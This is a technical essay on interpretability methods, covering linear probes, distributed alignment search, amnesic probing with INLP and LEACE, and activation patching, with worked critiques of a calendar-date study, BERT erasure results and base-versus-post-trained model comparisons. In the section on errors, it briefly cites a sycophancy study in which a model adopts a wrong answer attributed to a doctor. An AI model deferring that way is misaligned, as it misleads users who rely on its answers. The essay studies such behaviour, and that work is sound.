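Fadnavis and colleagues found those four directions with a variant of *distributed alignment search*. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the original method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. That method starts from a hypothesis about the steps a network carries out. For example, a network that judges whether (w = x) = (y = z) might first compute whether w = x.

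To test this, you run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and save both hidden states. You rotate the states, which means describing them along new perpendicular axes, and replace a few of the base's coordinates with the source's. Then you rotate back and let the network finish. If those coordinates hold the answer to "w = x?", the output should match what the hypothesised procedure gives when only that answer changes. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match as often as possible, while the network stays frozen. On this task, the best rotation matched on every swap. Geiger and colleagues never got above 73% when they swapped ordinary neurons without rotating, because each intermediate answer was spread over many neurons.

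The calendar study looks for the subspace whose removal makes the correct answer least likely, rather than swapping coordinates. This is a weaker test, because a damaging removal shows only that the model needs those coordinates. When a swap succeeds, the output changes to a particular new answer, so the swapped coordinates must carry a particular value.

The study also describes its objective inconsistently. In the main text, the search minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, −log p, with the subspace removed. That would find the four directions whose removal harms the model's predictions least. In the list of notation, the search maximises this quantity, and only that version fits the results. The logged losses are negative (−105.3 for the four-dimensional subspace), but −log p cannot be negative, so the program was presumably minimising log p.

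### Why the two subspaces differ

Let x be the hidden state, shifted so that its average is zero, let z be the property, and let f(x) be the model's output. The best linear predictor of z from x has weights

w = Σ⁻¹c,

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance of the hidden states and c = E[xz] is their covariance with the property. The function f doesn't appear. You could replace every later layer of the model and the probe would come out the same.

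Now remove a single direction, given by a unit vector u. The state changes by −(uᵀx)u, so to a first approximation the output falls by

(uᵀx)(uᵀg),

where g is the gradient of f at x. If the states vary equally in all directions, and independently of the gradient, the average squared change is proportional to uᵀGu, with G = E[ggᵀ]. The most damaging direction is therefore the top eigenvector of G, the direction to which the output is most sensitive on average. This time z doesn't appear.

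Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that there is no structural reason for the two directions to agree. I think that goes too far, because training can make them agree. If a linear output is fitted to predict z by least squares, its weights are also Σ⁻¹c, so the directions coincide. The calendar probe predicts a date, but the model has to produce a duration, so there was less reason to expect agreement. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example of agreement. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a probe along one axis was 100% accurate, and intervening along the same axis had a larger effect than at any other layer.

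The way a probe is fitted can also make it read unused directions. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to dividing by variance, so a direction in which the states barely vary can get a large weight from a small covariance with the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that sampling noise gives even an unused direction some covariance. The calendar probe had a penalty that limits this effect, but the hidden state's components along its directions were still unusually small. Removing four of these directions took away about 3% of the hidden state's length, compared with 4% for random directions and 19% for the damaging subspace.

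Another method in the study finds the directions in which the average hidden states for different dates differ, without dividing by variance. Removing four of those directions lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. So directions chosen purely from date labels can have a large effect on this model's accuracy, even though the probe's directions don't.

### What an angle of 88 degrees means

Fadnavis and colleagues compared the probe's subspace with the damaging one using *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the rows of U_P and U_M are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of U_P U_Mᵀ. The *readout–mediator angle* is the average of the principal angles. In Gemma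 2 2B it was about 88°, which seems like strong evidence that the probe and the model's computation are unrelated.

Two random subspaces would give nearly the same angle, though. Take a random unit vector in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and the part of the vector that lies in a fixed k-dimensional subspace has an expected squared length of k/d. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the average squared cosine is therefore k/d too, which gives a typical angle of

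θ ≈ arccos √(k/d).

With d = 2304 and k = 2, the squared cosine is 2/2304 ≈ 0.00087, the cosine is about 0.0295, and the angle is about 88.3°. The mean angle is slightly larger, about 88.6°, because averaging squares gives larger cosines more weight. With k = 4, the formula gives 87.6°.

High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many directions that are far apart. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) cites a result that in 100 dimensions, one can draw more than 12 million random lines with every pair at least 60° apart. In 2,304 dimensions, an angle of 88° is expected by default, even between two subspaces that both matter to the output.

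The angle does detect real overlap. When Fadnavis and colleagues repeated their search from different random starting points, the resulting subspaces were only 12° to 34° apart. But near the value expected for random subspaces, the angle poorly predicts the effect of removing a subspace. The subspace based on average states was 87.3° from the damaging one, and removing it lowered performance by 18.5 points. The subspace from another erasure method was closer, at 86.8°, but removing it did not lower performance.

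Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge that a subspace can be perpendicular to theirs and still affect the output. They prove an upper limit on the effect that falls as the angle grows, but the proof assumes that hidden states vary equally in all directions. In their data, the average states for the 365 days varied mainly along about 12 directions. If a subspace includes one of these, a tiny overlap can have a large effect.

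So the argument rests on the ablation, and an ablation that changes nothing is informative only if it removed what it was meant to remove. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a label could still be decoded with a score of 0.91 to 1.00 after the researchers tried to remove it at one layer, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used it. In the calendar study, the 0.6-point drop shows only that the model can do without the probe's directions. The model could hardly get 42% of these questions right while ignoring the dates, so it must be using them in some other form.

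### An untrained network passes the same test

Fadnavis and colleagues also ran their date probe on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. The probe's R² was 0.956 before the first training step, when all the weights were random, and 0.998 after training.

The prompt contains the name of the month, so the words themselves can account for this, as with the untrained copy of ELMo. By my calculation, a predictor that always guessed the middle of the named month would have an R² of about 0.977, higher than the untrained network's score and just below the 0.981 for Gemma's first layer. An R² of 0.981 is compatible with a typical error of around eight days, so even "almost perfect" decoding may be too coarse for counting the days between two dates.

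*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used a probe to read a measure of how drug-like a molecule is from a network that designs molecules. The probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probe was insensitive to what training had achieved.

Not every measure has this problem. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaning in individual dimensions of the hidden state instead of fitting a weighted sum of all of them. When the models' weights were random, none of the 175 candidate features passed the threshold in two models, and 11 passed in the third.

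### Does the removal just break the model?

The damaging subspace turned up in other models and tasks too. Each row of the table is for a four-dimensional subspace.

| Model and task | Normal accuracy | Damaging subspace removed | Average drop from random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, dates | 44% | 0% | 0.2 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, dates | 42% | 0% | 0.04 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, dates | 51% | 0% | 0 points |
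| Gemma 2 9B, dates | 51% | 6% | 0 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, adding single digits | 100% | 32% | 0 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, moving along a number line | 20% | 0% | about 1 point |

In the last two tasks, the probe's R² was 1.0. Removing its directions had no effect on addition and raised accuracy by 6 points on the number line. These tests used only 25 and 60 prompts.

A search for the most damaging subspace will tend to find a damaging one, but the damage may have nothing to do with dates. Geiger and colleagues found that their own search could steer even a random network if the network's hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its input. In the calendar experiment, accuracy also fell to 0% on 100 questions that the search had never used, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the result. Still, several details make me doubt that Gemma computes durations in this subspace.

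After the removal, Gemma never began its answer with a number, so the 0% doesn't come from miscounted days. The correct answer's negative log-likelihood also rose by about 69 nats. If the model had only lost all information about the answer and spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, the negative log-likelihood would be about 12.5 nats. The removal therefore made the correct answer far less likely than a uniform guess would.

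The subspace accounts for about 5% of the hidden state's squared length at the names of months, but 13% at the space after a month's name and 11% at the final word "is". It seems to contain information about the form of the question, such as the fact that a number should come next, more than information about the dates.

Fadnavis and colleagues checked for general damage by removing the same subspace on unrelated prompts. Accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 addition prompts and on 80 prompts that asked for the next number in a sequence, but fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on 80 subtraction word problems. In a separate set of 60 prompts, the model's most likely next word never changed for arithmetic or trivia and stayed the same for 85% of ordinary sentences.

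I find this convincing evidence that removing the subspace doesn't break the model in general, or even stop it from producing numbers. But the subspace could still be tied to the wording of the duration questions. On reworded duration questions, removing it cut accuracy by about half, from 17.5% to 8.5%. If the subspace held the durations themselves, removing it should have lowered accuracy more. A better test would be to copy the subspace's contents from a question about one pair of dates into a question about another, and see whether the answer changes to match.

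Gemma answered about as well without the probe's directions as with them, and this finding holds whatever the damaging subspace contains.

### What this means for diagnosing an error

Gemma got 58% of the duration questions wrong. Suppose you ran the date probe on those errors and could decode both dates. This would not show that the dates were available to the model and it failed to use them, because a network with random weights would also pass this test. The decoded feature may be a by-product of the input that the model does not use to answer the question.

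A model that had registered both dates might still not have computed the number of days between them, just as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 retrieved two numbers without adding them. A probe for dates can't distinguish that failure from one in which the model computes the right number but doesn't report it.

The ablations don't settle this either, because they mainly give evidence about the questions the model gets right. A removal lowers accuracy only by making correct answers wrong. The drop from 42% to 0% therefore shows that correct answers depend on the damaging subspace, but not why the model got the other 58% wrong.

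You would need to show that changing the decoded feature changes the answer on the errors in question. A single probe can mix features that pass this test with features that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into many small features and ranked them by how closely they matched a probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

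## Erasing a feature to test whether the model uses it

The calendar study removed only the directions of one probe, so the model could still have read the dates from the rest of the hidden state. *Amnesic probing* is more thorough. It removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a property, lets the model continue from the edited state, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If the model uses the property, it should do worse.

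This reasoning can fail in two ways. If you remove too little, the model may keep using what is left, so a property it depends on will look unused. If you remove too much, the model may do worse because it lost something else.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the test. They removed properties with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Null It Out* to remove gender from word representations. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

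1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. Call its weights v.
2. Replace each state x with x − v(v·x)/(v·v), which removes that direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

If the property has more values, the classifier has one list of weights per value, and each round removes all of those directions.

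A single round only guarantees that the first classifier stops working. A new classifier can often find the property along another direction, and it may take dozens of rounds before no new classifier can find it. Ravfogel and colleagues started with a classifier that perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier got 49.3% of them right.

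### Mean projection and LEACE

Later methods need only one step. *LEACE* (2023) proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a property from the hidden states exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the property. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. If we group the states by their value of the property, a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average state. For any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at that average score. If all groups have the same average state, no linear classifier can therefore have a lower average loss than the best one that ignores the state.

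For a property with two values, let c be the difference between the two average states. *Mean projection*, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaces x with

x − c(c·x)/(c·c).

*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) also uses the overall average state μ and the weights w = Σ⁻¹c, which point in the same direction as the best linear predictor from the calendar discussion. It replaces x with

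x − c(w·(x − μ))/(w·c).

LEACE reads a state along w to estimate how strongly it expresses the property, then subtracts that amount along c. Both formulas make the two averages equal. Among all linear edits of this kind that do this, LEACE changes the states least in mean squared distance. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the states average zero and vary equally in all directions, LEACE reduces to removing a single direction.

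### A toy model with a redundant copy

In the earlier toy model, h1 is +1 for yes and −1 for no, but h2 is now a copy of h1 that is right 90% of the time. The model uses only h2 and answers yes when h2 > 0, so it is also right 90% of the time. A classifier that maximises the gap between the yes and no groups puts all its weight on h1, because h1 is never wrong.

| Removal | State afterwards | Best linear rule | Model's accuracy |
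|---|---|---|---|
| None | (h1, h2) | 100% | 90% |
| One round of INLP | (0, h2) | 90% | 90% |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| LEACE | (0, h2 − 0.8·h1) | 90% | 90% |

After one round, the model behaves exactly as before because it reads the copy. Someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use information about the answer. The second round removes the copy, and the model can then only answer no.

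The last row shows a limit of the LEACE guarantee. The remaining number is +0.2 for most yes-cases and −0.2 for most no-cases, but a few yes-cases at −1.8 and a few no-cases at +1.8 bring both averages to zero. A logistic regression therefore does no better than chance. The model, however, uses only the sign, which still separates most cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that AUC can stay above chance when the group averages are equal.

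I chose this example to make the gap large. If both groups formed bell curves with the same average and spread, no threshold could tell them apart. I would still check how accurately simple thresholds can recover the property after using LEACE.

### What BERT does without grammar

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, which predicts words using the context on both sides. In their first setting, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. They removed six grammatical and semantic properties from its final hidden states, which have 768 numbers each.

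| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
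| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The first control removes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage comes from removing that many regardless of what they contain. For syntactic role, this causes nearly as much loss as erasing the feature itself.

In the second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching the correct label to each edited state, as 32 extra numbers, and retraining the final word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech and to between 92.7% and 97.0% for fine part of speech, named entities and phrase boundaries, but only to 73.8% for syntactic role. These figures overstate the recovery, because adding the labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

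Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information that this part of the model doesn't need. Probes found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common value. But removing this information slightly improved word prediction.

Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance to the task. I calculated a rank correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy from their table. But with six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this test could only have detected a very strong relationship. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can predict accurately.

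The most convincing result comes from a second setting, in which BERT predicted hidden words and got 57% right before the erasure. Erasing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners (words like "the" and "a") from 82.3% to 16.6%, but its accuracy on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". BERT predicted a noun or a verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200. You would expect such mistakes from a model that had lost information about parts of speech, and general damage wouldn't easily explain them.

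### What more precise removal changed

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives BERT's word accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

| Removal | Syntactic role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
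| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Removing syntactic role or fine part of speech with INLP damaged BERT less than removing random directions did, so under amnesic probing there was no evidence that BERT used either feature. For fine part of speech, this reverses the original result. INLP needed to remove 765 directions this time instead of 585, and removing that many random directions nearly destroyed the model.

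Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing that many random directions did almost nothing, so the comparison is much cleaner. All three properties passed, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to almost 97% in every case.

The original conclusion that BERT uses these properties therefore still holds, but the effects are far smaller. Removing syntactic role reduced performance by 87 points in the original study, compared with about 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The last two figures differ even though a probe could recover the role equally well after either method (14.3%, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common role). I would give more weight to the LEACE figure because LEACE changes the states less, but given the difference, neither figure should be treated as a definitive measure of how important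 syntactic role is.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already found that, in word representations, one mean projection followed by random projections had the same overall effects as INLP. Much of what INLP's later rounds do may therefore have nothing to do with the property being erased.

### Removing features that go along with the property

A precise method can still remove the wrong thing if the property is correlated with something the model needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied hidden states that hold the property in one part and the features needed for the task in another. They proved that a probe may use both parts, even if the part holding the property is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the task features help separate the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary.

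Kumar and colleagues tested this consequence on a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words like "no" and "never", so a model could use negation as a shortcut. They prevented this by training the model on examples that either all contained negation or all lacked it. Removing negation with INLP should then have had no effect, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the model used negation.

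The two controls may not catch this error. Removing random directions would mostly miss the task features, so it would do less damage than INLP. Restoring the property can also mislead, since it involves retraining. If negation matches the right answer in 90% of examples, the retrained final step can get 90% right from the restored label alone, even if the original model never used negation.

Mean projection and LEACE can also remove task features along with negation. If contradictions are more common among pairs with negation, the average state of those pairs also differs in the task features, and equalising the averages removes that difference too. The best remedy is to balance the data before fitting the removal, so that negation is equally common among contradictions and other pairs.

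It is hardly possible to erase part of speech from BERT without also removing some information about which word is correct, because a word largely determines its own part of speech.

### Traces that survive the removal

Even when linear removal succeeds, the property may remain in a non-linear form. In the gender experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got 81.6% after mean projection.

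One possible solution is non-linear removal, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a method that uses neural networks as the classifiers. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful removal may also do more collateral damage. Non-linear removal can also fail on new data. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) tried to remove differences between groups of students from models of their learning. In three of the settings, non-linear removal left 12% to 40% of the difference for students it had not been fitted to, while linear removal left at most 3%. I doubt there is a general solution, since the information could in principle be encrypted.

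Non-linear traces of an erased feature matter mainly before the final layer, because later layers can make them linear again. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found similar redundancy in a model that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance. Replacing the galaxy's image with a small blob of the same brightness lowered the model's R² from 0.931 to 0.556, so the model uses how spread out the galaxy looks. One attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, encoded this spread best. But disabling that head had almost no effect, because other heads carried the same information. When Zhang and colleagues erased the spread information from the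 output of the whole first layer, a probe could decode it again one layer later.

One response is to erase the property at every layer, a procedure called *concept scrubbing*. You fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited states to the next layer, fit LEACE again there, and continue through the last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69.

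The damage from repeated erasure may also accumulate, though. For three of the four Pythia models tested, scrubbing raised the error above that of a predictor that uses only word frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that, so I think the erasure damaged something else.

### Testing the removal methods themselves

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, studied BERT's choice between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They tried to remove the information about whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural without affecting the same information about "keys". They checked the result with separate probes trained on unedited states.

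*Completeness* measures how close the probe for the subject comes to a 50–50 guess. If the probe gives the singular probability p, completeness is the average of 1 − 2|p − 0.5| over the examples. *Selectivity* measures how little the prediction for "keys" changes, and *reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two.

At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same kind of classifiers as INLP but pushes the state towards the opposite value instead of deleting the property. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.83. Canby and colleagues concluded that removal may not be an effective approach.

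I think the completeness score understates how well removal works. A score of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 83%, but those predictions weren't necessarily right. If a probe predicted "singular" with 99% confidence for every edited state, the score would be close to zero, even if the states contained nothing about the subject. The probes weren't trained on edited states, so confident but meaningless predictions are quite possible. Canby and colleagues didn't test mean projection or LEACE.

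Their explanation for the low scores points to a deeper problem. English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so no real sentence produces a state without this information. The model may do badly on such a state only because it has never seen anything like it. For this reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, used LEACE only for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, and not for properties such as gender and occupation. Swapping states between real inputs partly avoids this problem.

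### When the model is already wrong

Most amnesic probing, like the calendar study's ablations, mainly gives evidence about the questions the model gets right. Elazar and colleagues broke their results down by part of speech, but not by whether BERT had been right. Diagnosing errors requires running the test separately on correct and incorrect answers.

The first step is to check that the property can be decoded on the inputs the model gets wrong, since otherwise there is nothing to erase. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) may contain an example where it can't be. When a prompt attributed a wrong answer to a doctor and the model adopted it, the accuracy of probes for the right answer fell below chance at one layer. But the probes were trained only on prompts without the hint, so the right answer could instead have moved to directions the probes didn't cover.

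If the model represents the property, removing it can test whether the model uses it. If the removal changes many correct answers but leaves the wrong ones as they were, the model wasn't using the information when it made those errors, as expected in a readout failure. The changes to correct answers show that the removal affected something the model can use. If no answers change, the model may be using another copy of the information.

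Erasing a feature leaves the model's outputs unchanged only if the scores stay the same as well as the answers. In the earlier toy model with the wrong threshold, removing h1 would change every score but none of the answers.

The toy model with the copy shows how the test can go wrong. All its errors are readout failures, since h1 always holds the right answer. Removing h1 alone leaves the wrong answers and their scores unchanged, which gives the correct diagnosis. LEACE, however, mixes h1 into the number that the model reads. This moves the score from −1 to −1.8 for a yes-case that the model gets wrong, so the model misleadingly seems to have been using h1.

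A second round of INLP misleads in another way. It removes the copy, so the model always answers no, which corrects half of its wrong answers. On the questions it had answered wrongly, the copy held the wrong answer, so the change shows that the wrong information was causing the output, but not whether the model used the right information.

A removal that works on average can also fail on the errors. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that after gender has been removed from a set of biographies as a whole, a classifier may still recover it among the nurses alone. The same can happen with errors, which are usually a small subset of the data. In the toy model after LEACE, reversing the sign of the remaining number gives the truth on every error. Concluding that the information is gone therefore requires a new probe, trained on errors after the removal and tested on other errors.

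## Exchanging internal states to find where a failure arises

Erasing a property can put a model in a state that no real input would produce. *Activation patching* reduces this problem by copying in hidden states that the model computed on another real input. To study an error, researchers copy hidden states between a run where the model succeeds and a similar run where it fails, looking for the states that account for the difference.

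### Patching step by step

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) describe suitable pairs of runs in *Fragile Reasoning*. A language model solves a school maths problem, but gets it wrong when someone rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars". A simple patching experiment on such a pair works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original problem and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the rewritten problem, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. The later layers continue from the edited state.
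3. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the successful run.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

A common measure is the logit margin m, here the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The share of the difference that the patch recovers is

share = (m_patched − m_failed) / (m_successful − m_failed).

If the margin is 3 in the successful run, −1 in the failing run and 2 after the patch, the patch recovers (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 75% of the gap between the runs. The margin is now positive, so the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one. A patch that moves the margin from −1 to −0.2 recovers 20% of the gap, but the answer stays wrong.

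The position of a successful patch helps distinguish missing information from unused information. Suppose a prompt gives a text and then asks about it. If replacing the states at the text's positions corrects the answer, the failing run's states there either lacked the needed information or held it in a form that later steps couldn't use. If replacing states helps only at positions after the text, the text's states may have been fine, and the model may have failed to use them.

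The result also depends on the layer patched. By the middle of the network, later positions already contain information from the text, so patching the text states may come too late to change the output. Copying the last position's state after the final layer always recovers 100%, because the output head uses only that state.

Patching reveals only the effects of what differs between the two runs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it keeps track of the language. Neither comparison would reveal the parts of the model that treat its two prompts alike.

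### Restoring a failing run or corrupting a good one

You can also copy states from the failing run into the successful one to see which of them make the answer wrong. This tests whether the model needs a state to answer correctly, while copying from the successful run into the failing one tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that restoring an internal state in a failing run and corrupting it in a successful run can give different results. Suppose a model has to add two numbers from memory and recalls both wrongly. Restoring only one number doesn't correct the sum, so neither seems to matter, even though corrupting either one in the successful run breaks the sum. Or suppose two attention heads supply the same information and the model needs only one. Restoring either head repairs the failing run, but corrupting just one in the successful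 run has no effect.

Some heads act as backups that become active only when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1 to the logit margin would seem to add only about 0.3.

The logit margin can also mislead when the model starts out wrong, because the wrong answer then usually has a high score. A patch that simply damages the model tends to lower that score, which raises the margin without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's score separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the way researchers corrupt the input could change the conclusions.

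### Patching between two versions of a model

The two runs can also come from two versions of a model given the same prompt. Laubrock used this approach to study *post-training*, the stages that turn a base model, which is trained to continue text, into an assistant. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. Because both versions started from the same weights, the layers of one can generally process the hidden states of the other.

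Laubrock compared six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. Linear probes measured what could be decoded from each model's states. To score the model's own answers, Laubrock used the difference in log probability between the two possible answers. Both results are given as sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

Here z converts a probability to the matching point on a standard bell curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1. If the scores rank the cases worse than chance, d′ is negative. Like the AUC, d′ doesn't change when a model favours one answer. The number of test items limits d′ to a maximum of 4.54 for 748 pairs of statements and 4.15 for 300.

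### Negated statements

In one task, the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models reached the maximum d′ of 4.54, but the models' answers often scored far lower.

| Model | d′ of the base model's answers | d′ of the post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
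| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time. A wrong threshold could explain that bias, but not why Apertus's scores ranked the statements worse than chance. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less reliable because the combined probability of "True" and "False" was only 18% in one model and 25% in the other.

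Laubrock then copied hidden states from the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus into their base versions, after layer 16 of 32. The prompt gave the question, then the statement, then an instruction to answer in one word. Copying only the states after the statement raised the base model's d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, about as high as the fine-tuned versions scored on the same 300 pairs (3.20 and 4.15). Copying the base models' states into the fine-tuned versions lowered d′ to 1.07 in OLMo 2 and −1.09 in Apertus.

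Laubrock also patched at other layers, and the results for OLMo 2 did not fit the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the models used the statement. At layer 12, patching in only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement raised the base model's d′ from 0.34 to 2.59 on 100 pairs. The fine-tuned model scored 3.09, so the patch transferred (2.59 − 0.34)/(3.09 − 0.34) = 82% of the difference. The base model's upper layers could evidently use a better representation of the statement when they received one.

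| Layer of OLMo 2 | Share transferred by the statement's states | Share transferred by the states after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The shares in a row don't have to add up to 100%, because each patch is a separate experiment and the effects of different patches can overlap. From layer 20 onward, patching the statement's states transferred nothing.

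Laubrock also traced the improvement in Apertus and the two Gemma models. The statement's states transferred at most 45% of the improvement in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In OLMo 2, the statement's states at layer 12 still transferred 75% when the statement came before the question. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before it processes the question.

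The probe results don't establish Laubrock's conclusion that the base models had already combined each fact with the negation, because every statement in the set was negated. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the answer, which the training labels would teach it to do. The base models might never have computed whether the negated statement was true. That would be an encoding failure, as when DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 never computed the sums.

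Another of Laubrock's results fits this explanation. A probe trained on statements without "not" ranked negated statements worse than chance in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe reached +0.69 and +3.05. A better test would be to train one probe on an equal mix of plain and negated statements. The probe could not then succeed just by detecting whether the city and country match, because half of the matching pairs would appear in false statements.

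### Human or AI author

Post-training had the opposite effect when the models had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The probes' median d′ was 1.35 on 300 short chat messages, 2.66 on 103 newspaper segments and 3.70 on 238 textbook summaries, while many of the models' answers were close to chance or below it. On the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by 0.34 on average. However, the effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried.

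Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes' success doesn't mean that the models had formed a judgment about authorship. The texts contained useful clues, and the hidden states preserved them.

The clues also differed between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages worse than chance. A model can therefore score below chance by relying on clues that work for another kind of text, without misusing any general sense of who wrote what.

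To locate the decline, Laubrock first used *model stitching*, which joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. This is equivalent to patching every position at the layer where the two meet. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base version and the other 24 from the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50.

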